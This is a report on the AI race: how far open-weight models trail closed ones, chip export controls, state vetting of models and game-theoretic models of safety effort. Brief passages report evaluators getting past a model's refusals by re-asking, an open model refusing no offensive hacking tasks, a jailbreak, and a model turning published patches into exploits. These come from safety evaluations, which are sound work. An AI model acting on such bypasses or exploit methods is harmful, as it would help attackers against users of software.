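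Developers choose whether and when to release a model's parameters, and they can change their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but Meta had moved towards closed ones by 2026. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work.

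Someone can also steal the same parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about nine days if the developer limited outgoing data to ten megabits per second. Nobody can say how much theft has contributed to the spread, because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to publicise it.

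### The "no moat" memo

The best-known argument that leaders cannot keep their advantage comes from a Google researcher's memo, which leaked in May 2023. The leak of Meta's LLaMA models prompted it. Meta had given the models to approved researchers that February, and about a week later someone posted the parameters online. Stanford researchers then fine-tuned the smallest one on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600, and the result seemed to answer questions much as OpenAI's model did. The Google researcher concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. He expected cheap improvements to small open models to outpace the big labs' progress, and he thought customers would refuse to pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

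He was right that no lab would keep an ability to itself for long, but the cheap copies were less capable than they looked. Later in May 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, found that they picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap in factual knowledge and problem-solving. The best open-weight models of 2026 come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Amazon, rather than from hobbyists with a few hundred dollars.

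He was also wrong about customers, who paid Anthropic $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 even though anyone could download a model only months behind its best. Buyers will evidently pay a lot for a lead of a few months, as long as the leader keeps renewing it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before the release of an open-weight model's parameters a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot AI released on 4 November, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight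 model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

Open-weight models lag further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) estimates the lag at six to seven months, using an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report in Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160 on the index. Its score fell between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

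The two estimates cover different models, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. Kimi's parameters became downloadable about five months after the closed model's release, a longer lag than the two months Raschka's general index gives for Kimi.

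The measured lag probably depends on the length of the tasks too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short hacking exercises and almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network. Developers can also practise for well-known public benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. A comment on *How far behind are open models* cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from November 2025, only matched a Claude model from nine months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

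All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available. A leading lab may have had the same ability privately for months before then, so the lag behind what the lab can do may be longer.

A rough calculation suggests how much followers gain from the leaders' work. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, a developer's effective compute grows 30-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same growth rate would be about eight months behind (log 10 ÷ log 30 years). A three-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute. Copied methods and distillation would have to make up the remaining factor of about four, unless the benchmarks overstate the follower's capabilities. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold.

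### What a few months are worth to defenders

Defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners have had that access since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than June's Mythos 5, an open-weight model had caught up with it by 4 November, about seven months after the announcement. Software companies can fix a lot of flaws in seven months, but many users are slow to install the fixes.

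A published fix can help attackers if users don't have the update yet. Firefox's developers publish code changes before users receive the update, and a model can study a change to work out which flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore have to deliver updates faster as well as find flaws earlier.

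Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that an attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a weaker but cheaper model can afford many more attempts.

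The strain on defenders was visible by October 2026, when a wave of serious software flaws became public. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) suggests that much of this wave came from people working harder to find and repair flaws. That would be encouraging, though Lambert expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

A lead of a few months would help defenders much less against a biological weapon than against a cyberattack. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Pilz and colleagues add that even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They therefore want governments to watch for abilities that favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

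## States as builders, funders and gatekeepers

A state could train a dangerously capable model itself, pay or direct companies to train one, control the supply of chips, or limit what private labs may do with their models. In 2023 most of the debate was about whether China, with its government's backing, would soon match GPT-4. By December 2026 no state had trained a leading model, but governments had become much more important as gatekeepers. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two of its best models offline for more than two weeks.

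| Role | What it takes | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Chips, experienced staff and a very large research budget | State-backed institutes in Beijing and Abu Dhabi trained large models, but no leading one |
| Funding or directing companies | Money, land and electricity, or influence over company leaders | China supports data centres and chipmakers; Gulf funds invest in American labs |
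| Controlling chips | Power over a step in production that nobody else can replace | The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022 |
| Restricting models | Legal authority over developers, and staff who can test models | Chinese chatbot rules, the EU's AI Act, and American vetting and export orders |

Very few states can control chips. American companies design the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Washington has leverage because this supply chain depends on American technology and runs through friendly countries. Restricting a model is easier because every government has legal power over the companies on its territory. However, only a few governments have a leading lab within their borders.

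### The dispute over China in 2023

People who expected China to catch up quickly pointed out that it had 162 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and had built one of the top ten with its own chips, so it seemed able to make up in quantity what it lacked in quality. Their strongest argument was that one sufficiently impressive American model might prompt the government to commit money, staff and spies all at once, which it had not yet done. Some expected a Chinese GPT-4 within about a year.

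In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) called such fears overblown. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. The models that had caused alarm were also weaker than they looked. WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of AI, had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu used prerecorded demonstrations to launch Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

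Censorship seemed likely to hold China back further. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models couldn't even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data, which is nearly impossible for text from the web.

In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview that June, Ding put the lag at one and a half to two years, the time Chinese labs had taken to match GPT-3. He blamed commercial pressure as well as a lack of resources. Alibaba and Tencent expected their labs to make money, so the labs could justify a huge model only after someone else had shown that it worked. Ding had reviewed 26 Chinese models and found nothing like the training on human feedback that had helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

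Other sceptics denied that there was a race. They argued that the Communist Party wanted narrow, controllable systems for surveillance and censorship, and had no interest in general intelligence. Because nobody can fully control what a language model writes, they expected a powerful one to eventually cause a political scandal and the government to shut it down. Critics replied that this argument took the Party's stated preferences at face value while Chinese labs were building language models.

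### DeepSeek and after

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, 21 months after GPT-4's release. A one-year forecast was therefore too short and a two- or three-year forecast too long, while the GPT-3 precedent was almost exactly right. The lag then shrank. DeepSeek's first reasoning model came out about four months after OpenAI's, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models have since narrowed the lag further on general benchmarks.

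Toner and colleagues were right that Chinese developers were following others, and none has yet taken the lead. But they underestimated how fast a follower can move, and Chinese developers did more than copy. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips in under two months, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. According to American Affairs, DeepSeek's technical advances have been overstated, but the shock they caused showed how complacent many Americans had become about China's lag.

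Censorship did much less damage than the sceptics expected. The government softened its draft rules, as Ding had predicted. The final version, from July 2023, exempted models that a developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Developers used training and filters to keep public models away from forbidden subjects, without any obvious loss in mathematics or programming. In April 2026, Chinese models took four of the top six places on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Ding had thought that Chinese companies could not use open release to spread their models.

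The Chinese state's aims are harder to determine. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI throughout the economy but none for reaching general intelligence, much as the sceptics would have predicted. But the state hasn't shut down the powerful language models either. Its largest contribution has been infrastructure. Hanso (2025) describes a national computing programme under which China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres by 2023. Capacity spread over hundreds of sites is useful for running models, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips close together.

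Nobody has tested the claim that China would overtake the United States with full state backing. Private companies brought China to within months of the frontier with far less money than a national project could provide. But even with more money, American export controls would have kept them from buying many more of the best chips.

### How the chip controls work

The US government issued the main export rules in October 2022. They require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any customer in China, not only the military, as Center for Humane Technology noted in a correction to an interview with Ding. They also cover chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology. Separate provisions restrict the machines, parts and software that China would need to make such chips itself. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on machines in 2023.

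The rules identify an advanced chip by a score:

score = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

In 2022 a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was meant to target chips for large clusters, but Nvidia got around it by slowing the connections on its A100 and H100 and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

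The government closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. It also added a lower tier, which starts at a score of 2,400 for most chips. To stop companies from selling several smaller chips instead, it set limits on a chip's score per square millimetre. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the lower tier's threshold.

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed at 16 bits | Score | Connection, GB per second | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
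|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's peak speed, but its memory is fast, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. That mattered more once developers began to rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, since both involve generating a lot of text.

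Policy has gone back and forth since. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December 2025 agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 for 25%. Under a January 2026 rule, the government reviews H200 licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. Beijing has also limited supply by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, which helps protect Huawei's market.

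The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so allowing its sale to China is a large concession if many are sold. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese developers can also rent chips they can't buy. In 2023 they could legally use advanced American chips through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, found that there was still no cap on how much a customer could rent, even for chips newer than the H200, and that cloud companies didn't publish how much they rented to China. Estimates of the chips inside China therefore understate what its developers can use by an unknown amount.

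### The data centre at Horinger

The best public evidence on a large Chinese site covers Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

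Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can draw. They excluded buildings in the campus's northern zone, which had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs on moving fans suggested which buildings were running. They counted three as operational and expected the fourth to start in December.

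The images can't show which chips are inside. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after sale. They also multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the area. They estimate that there are about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

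Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between about 3% and 12% of its capacity. Horinger is a reasonable choice for the comparison because only two other sites in the search looked likely to match or slightly exceed it. The gap will probably last, since Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

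Still, 81,000 H100 equivalents can train a large model. With every chip on one run at 35% utilisation, Horinger could repeat GPT-4's training in about eight days, complete a 10^26 FLOP run in six weeks, and repeat Grok 4's training in seven months. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in two weeks. Utilisation may be lower on Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature, but a single run the size of those for most 2026 Claude models looks feasible. China is at a greater disadvantage in the other work a leading lab uses chips for, such as running hundreds of experiments and serving millions of customers.

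### Whether the controls have worked

The controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. In September, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

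Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei, up from almost three times now. Multiplying the two advantages, Huawei's output from domestic memory would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei does better than that today, probably because it stockpiled foreign memory before the restrictions of December 2024.

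The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Asia Society points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three as the controls tightened. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025 while the United States kept a large lead in total computing, and argued that the computing lead mattered more. Chinese models came close that year but didn't quite catch up.

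These findings are compatible. Since a follower needs less compute than a leader, a chip shortage hurts China least on benchmarks. The shortage would matter much more if a Chinese lab tried to take the lead. It would also matter if AI did most AI research, since a country with seven times the chips could then run about seven times as many artificial researchers. The controls therefore give the United States better odds of reaching a dangerous capability first, but little time before China has it too.

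They may also help China's chip industry in the long run by giving Huawei a captive market. In 2021, Huawei's language model was one of the few to use Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

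### Washington as gatekeeper

The Trump administration came to office opposed to regulating AI, but changed its position because of Anthropic's Mythos. The model's ability to find flaws in banks' and governments' software led the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to call an urgent meeting with Wall Street's chief executives. In May 2026, President Trump refused to sign a first order on vetting models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed an order under which vetting is voluntary (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

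The order tells agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected partners. The process is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order can't be used to create a mandatory licence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government secrets, has a leading role. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute objected that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

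Ten days later the government intervened much more bluntly. Citing national security, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. According to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), the department was worried about a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and access returned gradually after more than two weeks. The government did this without passing a new law, by applying to finished models the same kind of power it had used on chips.

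The administration finished its vetting framework in August and discussed it with companies at the White House on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt. The exemption spares small developers, but vetting before release is the government's only chance to stop an open-weight model. More than a month later the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

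Vetting finished models does not limit what labs may research. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps banking and private messages secret, and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Unpublished discoveries by both companies had reportedly alarmed the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced restricted access to the findings but no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett 2026) reported that the agency denied slowing AI. If the NSA made the request as described, it is the first known American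 attempt to stop a line of AI research before it produced a product.

### Proposals for a state-led project

Some people want governments to go further and build the most capable models themselves. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would start some form of project to build general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not protect such a technology from foreign spies. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The programme would still rely on private developers, through long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

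A single national project would end the contest between American labs and could have better security than any of them. But it would also give very few people control of the technology, and rivals abroad might treat it as preparation for war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that China would sabotage such a project before it could succeed. Two years earlier, Wang had insisted that the United States had to move fastest. Others favour an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, which would avoid threatening the main rivals if they joined. No government has committed enough money to build one on the scale of a leading lab.

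The closest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The Energy Department is responsible for connecting the national laboratories' computers and data to AI for scientific research. The programme works with the companies that build frontier models rather than trying to replace them.

### Britain, the European Union and the Gulf

Britain has specialised in testing. Its AI Security Institute gets access to leading models made by foreign companies, and its results have been some of the best evidence on how well models can hack. The government also paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If every chip were used for a single training run, it would take about four months to repeat GPT-4's training and well over a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

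The European Union has the strictest general law on frontier models but no leading lab. The European Commission's 2025 plan for "AI gigafactories" called for public and private money to build sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as many as xAI had in one place in 2024.

Gulf states have money and energy. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute came nearest to a state-built frontier model with Falcon 180B in 2023, but its later models fell well behind. Gulf funds have since invested in American labs, and the United Arab Emirates is building a large data-centre campus with OpenAI as a customer. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia both need American licences for the chips, so Washington can decide how far they get.

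### Why no state has trained the leading model

Cost is part of the answer, though rich governments could find the money. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than double its request three years earlier, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic now spends over five times that on computing in a single quarter. At that rate, it spends about as much in a year as the entire Manhattan Project cost in today's money. No one has asked a legislature to approve similar spending on a public lab, and annual budgets suit the field poorly because developers must order chips and power years ahead.

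Private investors have also removed much of the need for government funding. The government had to pay for the atomic bomb because nobody could sell one, but a capable language model earns revenue long before it is dangerous. By the time governments took notice, companies had already hired most of the people who knew how to train such a model. A public lab would have to outbid those companies, and civil-service pay is far below what their researchers earn.

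For the United States, controlling private labs is cheaper than competing with them. It can buy their models, test them early and effectively switch them off, as it did with Anthropic's in June. China has a stronger motive to build its own models, since it can't rely on American companies. But a national project would have to take chips from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which already have the experienced staff. Pooling the chips would also not solve the shortage of memory.

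## Models of how a race changes safety effort

Private labs do most of the racing, while states act mostly as gatekeepers. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of how competitors decide how much effort to put into safety when rivals are close behind. In most of these models, fear of losing leads competitors to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. The models differ on whether more rivals, better information and more openness increase the danger, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the prize and how rivals can respond.

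### What a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

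A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Its expected payoffs are:

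undercut the leader: s − Δ

let the leader win: s × (1 − e)

The second team gains by undercutting the leader on safety if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

When enmity between the teams (e) is 0.8, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1. A longer lead or less enmity allows more safety. With e still at 0.8, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.75, which cuts the chance of disaster to 25%. At e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for total safety.

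### More teams and more information

In this model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. With n teams, the best team's average lead over the second best is μ/(n + 1), so the lead tends to shrink as teams are added. With μ = 1, it averages 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. The leading team puts less effort into safety when its lead is smaller, so adding teams raises the risk.

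Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table shows results from their formulas with e = 0.8. A higher μ means skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

| μ | Teams | Average lead | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
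| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every possible race. If it lowers s slightly, it wins a few more races but has more disasters in the races it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(e × n), which is 0.625 for two teams with μ = 1. Once capabilities are public, the leader can be that careful only if it is at least 0.5 ahead. With two teams, three quarters of races are closer than that, so the leader takes less care in them than it would have in ignorance. The extra care in the other races doesn't make up for this.

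Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Complete ignorance fairly described AI research in 2013, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Today's labs see one another's test scores within days of a release, and the leaders are usually weeks or months apart. In this model, a close race is very dangerous when scores are public.

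That conclusion depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a similar model with two states:

leader's odds of winning = exp(m × lead in score)

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time when m = 1 and over 99% of the time when m = 10. In this model, publishing the states' capabilities is safer than letting each state know only its own, unless m is high. After publication, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut their precautions drastically. When m is low, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting precautions, so the first effect is larger.

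The atomic bomb is an example of the harm that can come from not knowing a rival's progress. The United States hurried to build it partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

A long lead may not be safe either if the follower can deploy its technology without winning the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, waits until it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

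### The price of compute

The teams in these models can't buy more capability, but AI developers can. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, had each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B are constants that measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute helps with each task, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize, but if there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and there may be further losses.

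If the price of compute rises for identical developers, safety improves only when θ is greater than α/β. When a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. Cheaper compute therefore makes AI safer only when safety work keeps up with capability.

Nobody knows θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size. Those models could not hack a company's network, so the result may not hold for models that can. Compute has kept getting cheaper.

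They then considered subsidising compute for only one developer. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can spend freely on safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the favoured developer may use it to improve performance while the race continues, or its rivals may cut their precautions to keep up.

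If safety gets much harder as performance rises, a modest subsidy to the more productive developer does more good, or less harm, than one that helps the weaker developer catch up. In that case, Google and Microsoft may be keeping the race dangerously close by each supporting more than one leading lab.

Subsidising the more careful developer is safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the less careful developer thinks safety is trivially easy. With smaller differences between the developers, the subsidy can do harm. If the careful developer differs only in fearing disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, which then feels less pressure to cut corners. The careful developer doesn't cut many corners even when it falls behind.

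Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results with algebra, so they had a computer solve the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case tested. The argument for a very large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. A better AI model usually earns more money even without rivals, so a dominant lab might still use its advantage to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim would not be strictly true in that case.

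### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms share the pool, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

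They also found that a firm can expect to benefit from building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

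Suppose the winner's prize is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −2, and any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize but still bears the risk, so losing is worth −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. A lab leader can therefore sincerely call AI dangerous and ask for regulation while continuing to build it.

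The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also make it safer, since each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry, at least if success is measured by the risk once AGI arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

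UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. It finds that a publicly funded project that puts safety first could likewise make private firms more cautious, although it adds another competitor. Both results depend on rivals believing that the firm or project will stay careful.

### When two firms can hold each other back

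Firms in a long race can also watch what their rivals do and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop capabilities at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than full speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk may rise as capabilities move further above it.

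A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The firms can either race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety knowledge. The outcome depends on how high the risk from racing is, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, compared with two cutoffs:

| Risk from racing | What can last | Cutoffs if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
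| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than that, racing is worth it to both firms. The upper cutoff is what a firm gains by speeding up while its rival's speed stays the same. If the risk is greater than that, a firm is better off slowing down even if its rival never does.

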